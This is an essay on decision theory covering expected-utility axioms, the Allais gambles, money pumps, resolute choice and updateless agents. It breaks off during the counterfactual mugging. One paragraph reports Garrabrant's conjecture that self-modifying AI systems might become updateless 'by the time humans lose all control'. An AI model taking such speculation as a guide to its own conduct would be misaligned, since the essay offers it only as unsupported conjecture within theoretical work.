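# Coherence, updating and expected utility: what a decision theory must require of an agent's choices

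## What coherence, expected utility and updating mean

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, perhaps a machine) should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. The standard answer is expected utility theory, in which the agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest weighted average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, though it faces four major challenges: infinite value, goods that can't easily be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Its defenders usually argue from coherence. An agent whose choices don't fit together as the theory requires will, in some situation, give something up for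 nothing.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, attacked that defence in 2022 with an objection that is not among the four. A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, had asked why AI researchers still model dangerous systems as expected-utility maximisers, when neither people nor existing AI systems look much like them. Garrabrant replied that expected utility is a mistake in theory, a much stronger claim than that humans lack utility functions. Every argument for it that he knew of assumes that an agent, on observing something, stops caring about the possibilities in which it would have observed something else. He thinks a well-designed agent would keep caring about them.

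Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, agreed that expected utility suffers from "unwarranted updatefulness", but argued that a theory that never updates has no concept of coherence, because its agent makes only one choice, of a complete plan, and has no other choice for it to agree with. "Expected utility is no more a mistake than updatelessness," he wrote, and in his view neither theory can refute the other while both are incomplete.

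### Lotteries and utilities

In this literature, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. A job offer, for example, is a lottery if one can put probabilities on how the job will turn out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This order doesn't show whether she likes Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff or barely more than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. Suppose she is indifferent when that chance is 3/4. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the lottery has an expected utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. She likes Bangkok exactly as much, so its utility is also 3/4. She should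 therefore choose Bangkok over a lottery with a 50% chance of Cardiff, which has an expected utility of 0.5, but take the lottery if the chance is 90%, which raises its expected utility to 0.9.

The starting point and unit of the scale are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4, and every comparison between lotteries stays the same. The relative spacing matters, however, because averaging the numbers would be meaningless if they recorded only an order. For example, an even chance of outcomes scored 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average of an even chance of outcomes scored 0 and 5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the second lottery now wins by 5 to 3.

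All of this assumes without argument that the traveller judges lotteries by their weighted average. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern replaced that assumption with conditions on her preferences alone.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Write A ≽ B for "the agent likes A at least as much as B", and A ~ B for indifference. Write pA + (1−p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. The axioms are these:

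- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- *Transitivity*: its comparisons line up. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Continuity*: some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one that lies between them. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a p from 0 to 1 for which pA + (1−p)C ~ B.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers. For all A, B and C, and every p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

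A further background assumption is that the agent treats a lottery whose prizes are lotteries as one simple lottery with the same overall probabilities.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can assign utilities to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. In symbols, there is a function u for which A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B), where EU(L) is the sum of p(x) × u(x) over the outcomes x of L. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as in the holiday example.

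This is a representation result: if an agent's preferences have a certain structure, then a certain kind of number describes them. It doesn't follow that an agent must have preferences with that structure, or that anything bad happens to an agent without it. The theorem involves no trades, bets or losses. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything; it only has to prefer as if it did. The theorem also concerns a ranking of lotteries at a single moment, so it includes no observations and no sequence of choices. Since the mathematics involves no updating, Garrabrant must be objecting to the arguments people give for accepting the axioms, not to the theorem itself.

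Each axiom needs an argument of this kind because each has been doubted. On completeness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Continuity implies that a person would accept some sufficiently small probability of death for ten dollars. Many people deny this, but they take such a risk when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

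But Garrabrant's case rests on the independence axiom, which is also the axiom that turns a ranking into an average. By continuity, each outcome x is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and worst outcomes available. Let u(x) be the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. Now consider any lottery over outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. By independence, the agent is indifferent to replacing x₁ with its equivalent best-or-worst lottery, because everything else stays the same. Replacing every outcome in this way leaves only the best and worst outcomes, and the total probability of the best one is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, which is the expected utility. Independence also ensures that the agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one, so its ranking of lotteries has to follow their expected utility.

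For the traveller, an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam must therefore be as good as a 3/8 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. Her valuation is linear in probability, so raising the chance of Cardiff from 0 to 1% is worth as much to her as raising it from 99% to 100%. Without independence, she could still rank lotteries completely and transitively, and even score them, but a lottery's score would not have to be the probability-weighted average of its prizes' scores. She might prefer Bangkok for certain to a 70% chance of Cardiff, yet prefer a 35% chance of Cardiff to a 50% chance of Bangkok, with Amsterdam as the other prize throughout. Independence rules this out because the second pair is the first pair mixed half and half with Amsterdam. People often do switch in this way, most famously in the Allais gambles, discussed next.

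Using a different theorem does not remove the issue. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences among acts, but he needed the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence. Under this principle, if two acts have the same result whenever some event fails to occur, what that shared result is should not affect the choice between them.

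### Observations, policies and priors

Suppose now that the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss before going left or right. If the coin lands heads, going left is worth 4 units of utility and going right is worth 1. If it lands tails, left is worth 2 and right is worth 3. The agent's prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before any observation, gives heads and tails 1/2 each. A policy specifies what to do after every possible observation, so there are four policies here.

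| Policy | Expected utility from the prior | The same, if a plan to go right after heads adds 5 to the payoff after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left after heads, left after tails | 3 | 3 |
| Left after heads, right after tails | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Right after heads, left after tails | 1.5 | 4 |
| Right after heads, right after tails | 2 | 4.5 |

An agent that updates chooses after seeing the coin. If it sees heads, it considers only the heads branch, compares 4 with 1, and goes left. If it sees tails, it compares 2 with 3 and goes right. An updateless agent compares the expected utilities of the four policies under the prior, picks the best policy, and follows it however the coin lands. In the middle column, the two agents behave identically. The expected utility of a policy is a sum with one term for each branch, and an act in one branch doesn't affect the other branch's term, so the best policy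 consists of the best act in each branch.

That connection fails in the right-hand column. There, someone who can predict the agent's behaviour gives it 5 extra after tails if it is the kind of agent that would have gone right after heads. The updating agent still goes left after heads, because the bonus is then out of reach and 4 is more than 1. Its policy is worth 3.5, though one worth 4.5 was available. The updating agent follows separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The updateless agent violates this principle and does better as judged from the prior, but worse if the coin lands heads.

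Garrabrant's case for not updating starts from situations like this one. Before the toss, the updating agent would rewrite itself into an agent that goes right after heads. It isn't what Garrabrant calls reflectively stable, because it would change its own way of deciding if it could. He holds that reflectively stable agents are updateless.

Both agents in the table maximise expected utility, with the same prior and the same utilities. An agent can refuse to update and still maximise expected utility, and the best-known updateless theories score policies by their expected utility. When others in the thread pointed this out, Garrabrant answered that those theories still use the formula even though the reason for it no longer applies. Each policy results in a lottery over outcomes. An updateless agent could have any complete ranking of lotteries, including one that violates independence, and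 choose the policy whose lottery it ranks highest. He claimed only that a rational agent doesn't need a utility function, not that it can't have one.

### Four things called coherence

The word "coherence" covers several requirements in this debate, and much depends on which one is in play.

It can mean consistency among the preferences an agent has at one time. Transitivity is a requirement of this kind, and so is independence.

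Coherence can mean consistency across menus, where a menu is the set of options open in one decision. This requirement applies only when there are at least two menus. For example, a traveller might pick Bangkok when Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are all available, then pick Amsterdam over Bangkok when the flights to Cardiff are full. No fixed ranking of the cities explains both choices. Decision theorists study this kind of consistency using a choice function, a rule that takes any set of available options and returns the ones the agent may choose.

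Then there is agreement between plan and act over time, or dynamic consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the story of Ulysses, who wants to sail freely past the sirens, hear them sing, and go home to Ithaca. If he sets out on that plan he will abandon it as soon as he hears them. A naive Ulysses sets out anyway. A sophisticated one predicts his own change of mind and has the crew tie him to the mast, which costs him some dignity but gets him home. A resolute one would choose the plan at the start and carry it out, even where a fresh evaluation favoured staying. (The singing changes what Ulysses wants, whereas an agent that updates on a coin toss keeps its wants and changes which possibilities it counts. The gap between plan and act can open either way.)

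Finally, coherence can mean avoiding dominated results. A result is dominated if an available alternative is better in some possible case and worse in none. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay defending expected utility, gives an example. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she has some use for apples, she would have done better not to trade, whatever an orange is worth to her.

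An agent can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Ulysses at the dockside has an orderly ranking but will still break his plan. An agent that picks a policy and sticks to it will act as it planned whether or not its preferences satisfy independence, and if it prefers more money to less, it will not pick a policy that throws money away. One participant in the thread objected that an updateless agent must already accept independence, since otherwise it could not be consistent over time. That would follow for an agent that re-evaluates its options after each observation, but an agent that never re-evaluates stays consistent by following the policy it chose at the start.

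The usual defence of expected utility is that an agent should avoid dominated results, the last of the four requirements, and that its preferences at any one time should therefore satisfy independence, the first. Garrabrant accepts the premise but denies that the conclusion follows. He locates the error in the passage of Yudkowsky's essay where the agent's situation changes after it has "observed the coin and updated on its state". Nesov is mainly worried about consistency across menus, because an agent that chooses one policy, once, faces a single menu and never decides what it would choose from a different one. The requirements in dispute are therefore independence and consistency across menus. Neither man recommends dominated results, and both updating and updateless theorists claim to provide consistency over time.

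Garrabrant's claim about every known argument for utility looks too broad if read as covering more than arguments from loss. Some people accept independence because it seems intuitively right that a part shared by two lotteries gives no reason to prefer either. This intuition involves no observation and no coin. He could answer that the intuition only seems safe because people are used to ignoring whatever did not happen, but he didn't argue for that explanation in the thread. His most careful statement was that if the usual style of argument for independence persuades someone, they should probably also be persuaded by the arguments that lead an agent to update, and so to be reflectively unstable.

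His claim is also about ideal agents, not the systems that engineers now train. Another participant suggested that updatelessness might be as remote from real machine-learning systems as expected utility is, and asked whether he expected such systems to be updateless. He said no, or at least probably not by the time humans lose all control. But he thought that systems able to inspect and easily modify themselves might quickly converge on reflective stability, and with it updatelessness. He thought the reasons people give for expecting such a system to develop a utility function were equally good reasons to expect it to stop updating, in which case it might never develop a utility function. These were conjectures, and he cited no trained system to support them.

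Garrabrant was not sure that he and Nesov disagreed when Nesov made his point about the single decision. He granted that updateless theories leave little room for talk of coherence, and took this as another reason to find their use of expected utility strange. Nesov instead insisted that any decision theory needs a place for coherence "of unclear kind" and is defective without one. His argument for this, which comes later, depends on an agent that faces many decisions.

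Their exchange leaves three questions open:

1. Must every decision theory contain some principle of coherence, or is it enough to say which single plan is best?
2. If it must, can an updateless theory have such a principle, and over what would the principle range, given that the theory recognises only one choice?
3. Is expected utility mistaken or incomplete? A failed argument for independence would show that agents are free to violate it, which is less than showing that those who satisfy it go wrong. And a theory can be incomplete by being right about a limited class of decisions, in which case one would want to know where the class ends.

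## The Allais gambles in two stages: how updating supports independence

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which sensible people violate independence. Yudkowsky gives a simplified version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the essay in which Garrabrant thinks he has found the error. An agent chooses between:

- 1A: $1 million for certain
- 1B: a 90% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing

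It also chooses between:

- 2A: a 50% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing
- 2B: a 45% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing

Most people pick 1A and 2B, and each choice seems reasonable on its own. 2A is the same as a coin toss that yields 1A on tails and nothing on heads, and 2B is the same toss with 1B in place of 1A, since half of 90% is 45%. Independence therefore rules out picking 1A and 2B together, just as it ruled out the traveller's reversal over Bangkok and Cardiff.

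No utility function fits both answers. Let the utility of nothing be 0, and let a and b be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Preferring 1A means a > 0.9b. Preferring 2B means 0.45b > 0.5a, and doubling both sides gives 0.9b > a. Yudkowsky concluded in an earlier post, *The Allais Paradox* (2008), that the pattern has nothing to do with money mattering less as one gets richer, because the contradiction arises whatever a and b are. Someone who gains less than a ninth as much utility from the extra $4 million as from the first million should choose 1A, but should then choose 2A as well.

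It doesn't follow that the usual answers do anyone any harm. Yudkowsky's argument that they do is a money pump.

### A penny each way

An experimenter shows the agent a switch with two positions, A and B, and announces a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, the agent gets 1A or 1B, depending on the switch.

1. The switch starts at A, so the agent faces a 50% chance of $1 million, which is 2A.
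2. Before the toss, the experimenter offers to move the switch to B for a penny. The agent prefers 2B to 2A, so it pays.
3. The coin lands tails. The agent updates: it stops counting heads as a possibility and sees a choice between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million.
4. The experimenter offers to move the switch back to A for another penny. The agent prefers 1A to 1B, so it pays again.

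| Course of action | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch at A | nothing | $1 million |
| Pay to move it to B, then leave it | lose 1¢ | 90% chance of $5 million, less 1¢ |
| Pay to move it to B, then pay to move it back | lose 1¢ | $1 million, less 2¢ |

The agent has followed the bottom row, which is worse than the top row however the coin lands.

Garrabrant rejects step 3. An agent that doesn't update keeps judging policies by the lotteries they offered before the toss. When the second offer comes, paying again would follow a policy worth slightly less than 2A, and declining would follow a policy worth 2B less a penny. The agent preferred the second policy before the toss and still does, so it declines. It has paid only once, for a switch position it wanted. Its choice after tails looks strange, though. It could have a certain million for a penny, but it accepts a 10%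 chance of nothing because of a preference it formed when heads was still possible.

Even against agents that do update, the pump is incomplete, because the agent in Yudkowsky's story doesn't know about the second offer when it accepts the first. Johan Gustafsson, whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends expected utility with pumps against violations of other axioms, such as transitivity, as well as independence, requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance. Losing to someone who knows more than you needn't be irrational. An agent that knew about both offers could foresee that it would pay to return to A after tails. It would then refuse to pay the first penny, and the pump would fail. A stronger version avoids this problem, but it is easier to follow after the general result.

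### Why three premises yield independence

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that the problem doesn't depend on Allais's particular numbers. Later writers have divided up his assumptions in different ways, and the division used here is close to Bradley and Stefánsson's in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. Suppose an agent prefers A to B when those are its only options, and let C be any other lottery. With probability p, the agent gets to choose between A and B, and otherwise it gets C.

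1. By separability, an agent that reaches the choice prefers A, just as it would if there had never been any chance of C.
2. By dynamic consistency, the plan it prefers in advance agrees with that later preference, so it prefers planning to take A to planning to take B.
3. By reduction, it ranks each plan as it ranks the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities, so it prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C.

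That is independence. The same steps work for indifference, which gives the axiom in both directions.

Separability is appealing because outcomes that can no longer happen seem to give no reason for doing anything. Dynamic consistency rules out preferring a plan that one will later prefer to break. Reduction is the easiest of the three premises to overlook. It implies that a 45% chance of $5 million is equally good whether it comes from one draw or from a coin toss followed by a 90% chance, so it rules out caring about when uncertainty is resolved.

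The proof uses updating in its first line, through separability. But separability implies independence only together with the other two premises, and an agent can give up separability and still satisfy independence, as the updateless expected-utility maximiser in the coin-toss example did. Hammond's proof does not show which premise a person with Allais's preferences should give up.

Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, sorted the replies to Hammond by the premise each one drops. He also explained the practical advantage of expected utility, which is that its users can ignore whatever might have happened but didn't, work out the best way forward from where they are, and still carry out the plan they would have made at the start. Anyone who gives up independence loses some part of this advantage.

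### Ways to keep the preferences

A naive chooser, like a Ulysses who sails without precautions, violates dynamic consistency without noticing. Even if it knows both of the experimenter's offers, it plans to move the switch to B and leave it there, pays a penny to move it, sees tails, and then pays again to move it back.

A sophisticated chooser foresees that it would later pay a fee to switch back to 2A, so it declines the first offer and keeps 2A without paying anything. It would have preferred 2B, but it knows that it wouldn't stick with that choice.

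The stronger pump exploits that knowledge. Suppose the agent can set the switch however it likes after tails, for free, and that before the toss the experimenter offers to weld the switch at B for a penny. The agent predicts that if it refuses, it will choose A after tails and so be left with 2A. It prefers 2B less a penny, so it pays for the weld. But it could have refused the weld and set the switch to B after tails, which would have given it the same prize and saved the penny, however the coin and the later draw turned out. So a sophisticated chooser that knows everything in advance can still end up with a dominated plan.

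*On The Independence Axiom*, an attack on expected utility that Ihor published on LessWrong in March 2026, first presented sophisticated choice as safe from money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that a sophisticated chooser can end up paying for something it could have kept for free, which is a money pump. Ihor conceded the point in a footnote.

Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, defends the sophisticated chooser by arguing that the cheaper plan was never really available, since the chooser would not have carried it out. This defence has some merit if the question is only whether paying for the weld was sensible. But the plan was unavailable only because of the agent's own preferences and its way of acting on them. Gustafsson makes this reply in defence of his money-pump argument against cyclic preferences. He accepts that the first choice may be perfectly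 rational given the preferences, but he means to criticise the preferences themselves.

Resolute choice, which Edward McClennen set out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), gives up separability instead. As Wakker describes it, the agent ranks all available plans by the lotteries they produce and follows the best one. It leaves the switch at B even without the weld. No sequence of offers can make it abandon its plan partway, because it has already decided how to answer them all. An agent that follows a policy chosen from its prior does the same thing, so Garrabrant's agent is a resolute chooser whose starting point is its prior.

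One drawback of being resolute is that the agent passes up a million dollars it could have had for certain. Another is complexity, because the agent's decision today depends on all the things that might have happened in the past and didn't. Economists since Robert Strotz in the 1950s have also doubted that anyone can stick to such a plan without some way of binding themselves to it, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast.

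Wakker found a further complication that bears on Nesov's worry about consistency across menus. Suppose a coin toss leads either to a choice among X (an even chance of $112), Y (an even chance of $100) and Z ($40 for certain), or to a choice between P (an even chance of $100) and Q ($40 for certain). He scores whole plans with a formula that violates independence:

| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| X on one side of the toss, P on the other | 26.0 |
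| Z and Q | 25.7 |
| Y and P | 24.2 |
| Z and P | 23.9 |

A resolute agent plans on X and P. If X is removed before the agent makes its plan, the best remaining plan is Z and Q, so the agent takes Z if the coin leads to the choice between Y and Z. Most earlier writers would have held the unreached choice fixed at P, as in the original plan, and on that assumption the agent takes Y. Its ranking of Y and Z would then depend on what X had been like, although X is no longer available. Wakker instead lets the agent revise the unreached choice too, and proved that resolute choice then amounts to maximising a single score over the available options. So an agent can violate independence, ignore separability, and still choose consistently from different menus at one point in a problem. This is less than Nesov would want, because the agent's scores still depend on which options lay on the branch that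 didn't happen.

Mark Machina makes a closely related proposal in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). He also drops separability, but his agent doesn't have to override what it wants after the toss, because its preferences then still depend on the risk it ran of getting nothing. He describes such a risk as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", much as a meal is gone once you've eaten it but still affects what you want next. His best-known example is a parent with one treat to give to two children. The agent therefore wants 1B after tails, and wants 1A when no coin came first. Machina also responds to the problem of complexity by suggesting that the agent may ignore risks from long ago once their effect on the present has faded.

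Bradley and Stefánsson don't think this fits people's reasons for choosing as Allais described. Some want to eliminate the risk of ending up with nothing, and others want to avoid the regret of having turned down a sure million. After tails, the agent can do both by taking 1A. The risk it ran before the toss doesn't change that. So an agent with either motive ought to take the million, and Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that it should give up reduction. If a single draw after the choice settles everything, no option offers certainty, and the agent chooses 2B. If it chooses after the coin toss, it plans from the start to take 1A after tails, and it carries out that plan. It would rather choose after the toss than before.

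This agent's preferences are consistent over time, but it ranks the same chances of the same prizes differently depending on the order in which it learns things. Such preferences can lead it to turn down free information or to pay for a change in timing. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this as reasonable for anyone who cares about chances for their own sake, and they extend their account to bets whose odds are unknown. The updateless agent, as Garrabrant described it, can't adopt their solution, because it ranks policies by the lotteries they produce, as reduction requires. It can violate independence only by giving up separability.

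### Gustafsson's dilemma

Much of this depends on whether resolute choice makes sense. Gustafsson thinks it doesn't, and Thornley summarised his argument in the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*. After tails, the resolute agent has the switch at B and can move it to A for free. If it prefers 1A at that moment, leaving the switch at B goes against its present preferences, which seems a poor way to get what it wants. If it doesn't prefer 1A, it has replaced its preferences with others that suit the plan. That may protect it from money pumps, but it doesn't justify the preferences it had before.

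Ihor replied that the agent's preferences were about whole plans throughout. For Allais's gambles, this would mean that the agent prefers 1A to 1B when they are the whole problem, but prefers 1B to 1A when they follow a toss that could have left it with nothing. It would hold both preferences before and after the toss, and act on them at every step.

This answer seems good as far as consistency goes. The dilemma works only if "the agent prefers 1A to 1B" means that it prefers 1A wherever that choice turns up, and inferring that from the agent's original preference requires assuming separability. Gustafsson assumes a form of separability for most of his book and defends it against resolute choice near the end. Someone who finds separability obvious will think the agent's preference for 1B after tails is perverse, but that wouldn't make it incoherent.

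The reply does raise the question of where a plan begins. Anyone offered 1A and 1B today has already lived through many chance events, and if all of these count, nobody ever chooses between 1A and 1B in isolation. This matters for an agent that judges everything from its prior. Under the prior, the offer itself was uncertain, so the "certain" million is only a small chance of a million, and the gambles in both of Allais's pairs are mixed with many other possible outcomes. An updateless agent that especially values certainty might therefore never meet an option that is certain. It could still violate independence in other ways, but Allais's pattern appeals because of the sure million, so it is not an obvious guide to what those violations would be.

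### Whose standards the agent fails

In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Johanna Thoma challenges Hammond's argument in a different way, by asking what we are measuring when we say that an agent does badly by its own lights. Her example, Frieda, has Allais's original preferences. Frieda prefers $1 million for certain to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet she prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In the staged version of the second choice, one of 100 tickets is drawn, and tickets 1 to 89 win nothing. If the ticket is one of the other eleven, Frieda learns this and then chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million on ten of the eleven. She takes the million, though at the outset she would have planned to gamble.

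Suppose first that Frieda's attitudes to lotteries are among her ends, so that she wants a particular lottery as she might want a house. If what matters is how she ranks the lotteries still open to her, she is right to take the million, and her earlier preference is no objection. If what matters is how she ranked the lotteries she faced at the start, she ought to gamble, and she need not follow her ranking of the options that remain. If both rankings matter, she must compromise between them. None of these standards requires her to change her preferences to remove the conflict. Hammond can condemn her only by applying one standard to one of his premises and another to the rest.

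Thoma adds that anyone who treats attitudes to lotteries as ends will have trouble justifying even the rule against choosing dominated options. A person who badly wanted to know in advance what they would get could reasonably choose a sure prize worse than every prize in the alternative lottery.

Suppose that only outcomes are ends and lotteries are means. We can then criticise Frieda if she pays to bind herself to the gamble, the equivalent of paying for the weld, because she ends up poorer whichever ticket comes up. But Thoma argues that if she cares only about outcomes, rationality leaves her a good deal of freedom about risk. If the Cookie Monster wants only cookies, it seems permissible for it either to keep 40 of them or to give them up for a coin toss that yields 100 or nothing. In that case Frieda doesn't have to act on her preference for the safe option. She can refuse to pay and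 then either gamble or take the million, and she wastes nothing either way. Adopting separable preferences is therefore only one way to avoid the loss.

Thoma argues convincingly that avoiding losses doesn't require independence, but defenders of expected utility can resist the step about the Cookie Monster. The philosopher John Broome also holds that reasons for choosing come from outcomes, and he takes this to support separability: if all that matters is what happens in each possible case, it's hard to see how the cases could matter in combination. Thoma says it is up to Broome to prove this, but she doesn't show that he can't. Her solution also lets an agent act against its ranking of lotteries whenever this is convenient, which leaves the ranking with little role in guiding its choices. And those who read preferences off choices, as Bradley and Stefánsson do, would say that if Frieda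 gambles, she simply prefers gambling at that point, which is Machina's view again.

The standard that Frieda should still follow her ranking of the original lotteries after some tickets have been ruled out is close to updatelessness. Thoma calls it intuitively implausible and doesn't pursue it. But she isn't considering agents whose behaviour others can predict, and Garrabrant's reason to accept the standard depends on such prediction.

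Katie Steele, in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), is more sympathetic to Hammond. She criticises his argument but replaces it with one based on sure losses, which she thinks achieves his aims better. This is an improvement, because someone whose situation has changed has little reason to mind ending up with a lottery they once ranked lower, but good reason to mind being poorer whatever happened. But on Thoma's description, an agent suffers this kind of loss only because it will act on its later preferences and knows that it will. The argument therefore works against sophisticated choosers, but extending it to resolute ones requires a further reason why an agent must follow its preferences among the options still open. Steele is among those who doubt that acting against those preferences can be rational.

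In her earlier dissertation, *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) argues that the core requirements of expected utility theory bind only agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts. If so, an agent may or may not want coherence, and Nesov's claim that every decision theory needs it would have to rest on something besides the agent's interest in getting good outcomes.

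### Does maximising growth violate independence?

A sensible decision rule that violates independence would strengthen the case against the axiom. Ihor proposes one from ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, in which an agent should maximise the long-run growth rate of its wealth.

Suppose a coin is tossed repeatedly, and each time heads adds 50% to your stake and tails takes away 40%. If you stake everything each time, your average wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in the long run almost everyone who plays this way loses about 5% a round, and the average rises only because a few extremely lucky players win so much. If you stake a quarter of your wealth instead, one head and one tail multiply it by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, or about 0.6% growth a round, which is the highest long-run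 growth rate possible in this game.

When gains and losses compound like this, maximising growth means ranking bets by the expected logarithm of wealth. Ihor says that when they add up as fixed sums instead, it means ranking bets by expected dollar value. The right scale for wealth therefore depends on the process the agent is in. He infers that growth-maximisers violate independence, because changing the common part of two lotteries can change the process and with it the scale. He argues that they are safe from money pumps because they are resolute, meaning that they choose a strategy for the whole course of their wealth and stick to it.

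A commenter objected that an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who cares about the logarithm of final wealth would make the same choices. That agent has one fixed utility function and satisfies independence by construction. It bets differently in different circumstances because the bet that best serves its goal changes. The objection is clearly correct in the compounding case, where the logarithm of final wealth is a sum with one term for each round, so staking a quarter is best in every round regardless of earlier results. An agent that started afresh after each toss would bet exactly as one that stuck to a plan. Another commenter noticed that Ihor hadn't given any example in which a fresh evaluation would lead a growth-maximiser to abandon its strategy, and without one there is no reason to call that agent resolute.

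Ihor answered that the two agents choose differently when bets add fixed sums, since the logarithm makes an agent cautious about such bets and his theory doesn't. The objector replied that the difference disappears for bets that are small compared with the agent's wealth, and that caution is right for large ones, because an agent that simply averages over outcomes when it could lose half its wealth isn't looking after its long-run growth. Ihor's agent might really reverse its preferences in the remaining case, lotteries that mix a compounding process with an additive one, but he only outlined that case, without numbers. He also granted that his agent ranks final wealth together with the process that produced it, and that independence would hold again "by definition" if the process counted as part of the outcome. His theory is therefore at best an unproven example of a reasonable rule that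 breaks the axiom.

His argument about the Allais gambles themselves is weaker. He argues that when the common part of two lotteries provides a large safety net, it is sensible to take more risk with the rest. One commenter observed that people do the reverse. In Allais's original choices, people play safe when the common part is an 89% chance of a million and take the risk when it is an 89% chance of nothing.

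Ihor also holds that the updating Garrabrant complains about is formally the same as the branch-by-branch evaluation that independence expresses. Hammond's result doesn't support this, because updating corresponds to separability, and separability and independence can each hold without the other. Wei Dai, who first wrote up updateless decision theory, gave a better account of the connection in the comments. The theory arose partly because he noticed in 2009 that some kinds of uncertainty don't seem to obey independence. He still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematical facts, calling it "a temporary placeholder", and as far as he knows nobody has replaced it.

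### Richer outcomes

Many people think that the common choices in Allais's gambles don't violate independence. Getting nothing feels much worse after turning down a certain million than when you would probably have got nothing anyway. If these are two different outcomes, we can give them different utilities, and then the calculation with a and b no longer leads to a contradiction. Thornley raised this against Ihor, who replied that we can always describe outcomes finely enough to make any choice fit. Independence would then be compatible with every pattern of behaviour, so we couldn't use it to show that anyone had chosen badly.

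A commenter suggested testing the disappointment explanation by sending the prize to a charity and never letting the chooser find out what it received. If people still chose as Allais predicted, disappointment couldn't be the reason. Nobody in the discussion knew of such an experiment. One participant said they would still make the usual choices, at least for a charity that was short of money, but that might just be because the first million would do much more good than the next four. Thoma doesn't think we need the data, because we can imagine an agent that cares only about money and still has Allais's preferences, and this agent is also irrational under expected utility theory.

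In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky accepts that someone might value the feeling of certainty, but he doubts that a minute of comfort before the draw is worth giving up a good chance of another $4 million. That may be good advice about what to value, but the money pump was supposed to work whatever the agent valued.

Independence has content only if there is a limit on how finely we may divide up outcomes. Gustafsson proposes that two outcomes should count as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. This rules out the most extravagant redescriptions, but it also means we can't tell whether Allais's choosers violate independence until we know whether it is rational to care about a million dollars one might have had. An updateless agent's concern with branches that didn't happen raises the same difficulty. If that concern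 is rational, Gustafsson's rule lets us include those branches in the descriptions of the outcomes, and the agent may satisfy independence. To show that the concern is irrational, we need an argument that doesn't rely on independence.

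## The counterfactual mugging: one policy and nothing to be coherent with

When participants in the 2022 thread asked Garrabrant what he meant by an updateless agent, he suggested "the kind of mind that might get counterfactually mugged", referring to a problem Nesov had posed on LessWrong in 2009. The problem gives an agent a reason to care about a possibility it has seen ruled out, and it helps explain why Nesov thinks an updateless agent has nothing to be coherent with.

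### One coin, two evaluations

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagined a being called Omega that never lies and reliably predicts what people will do. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 on tails. You first hear about the game after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money.

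| Policy | If tails | If heads | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

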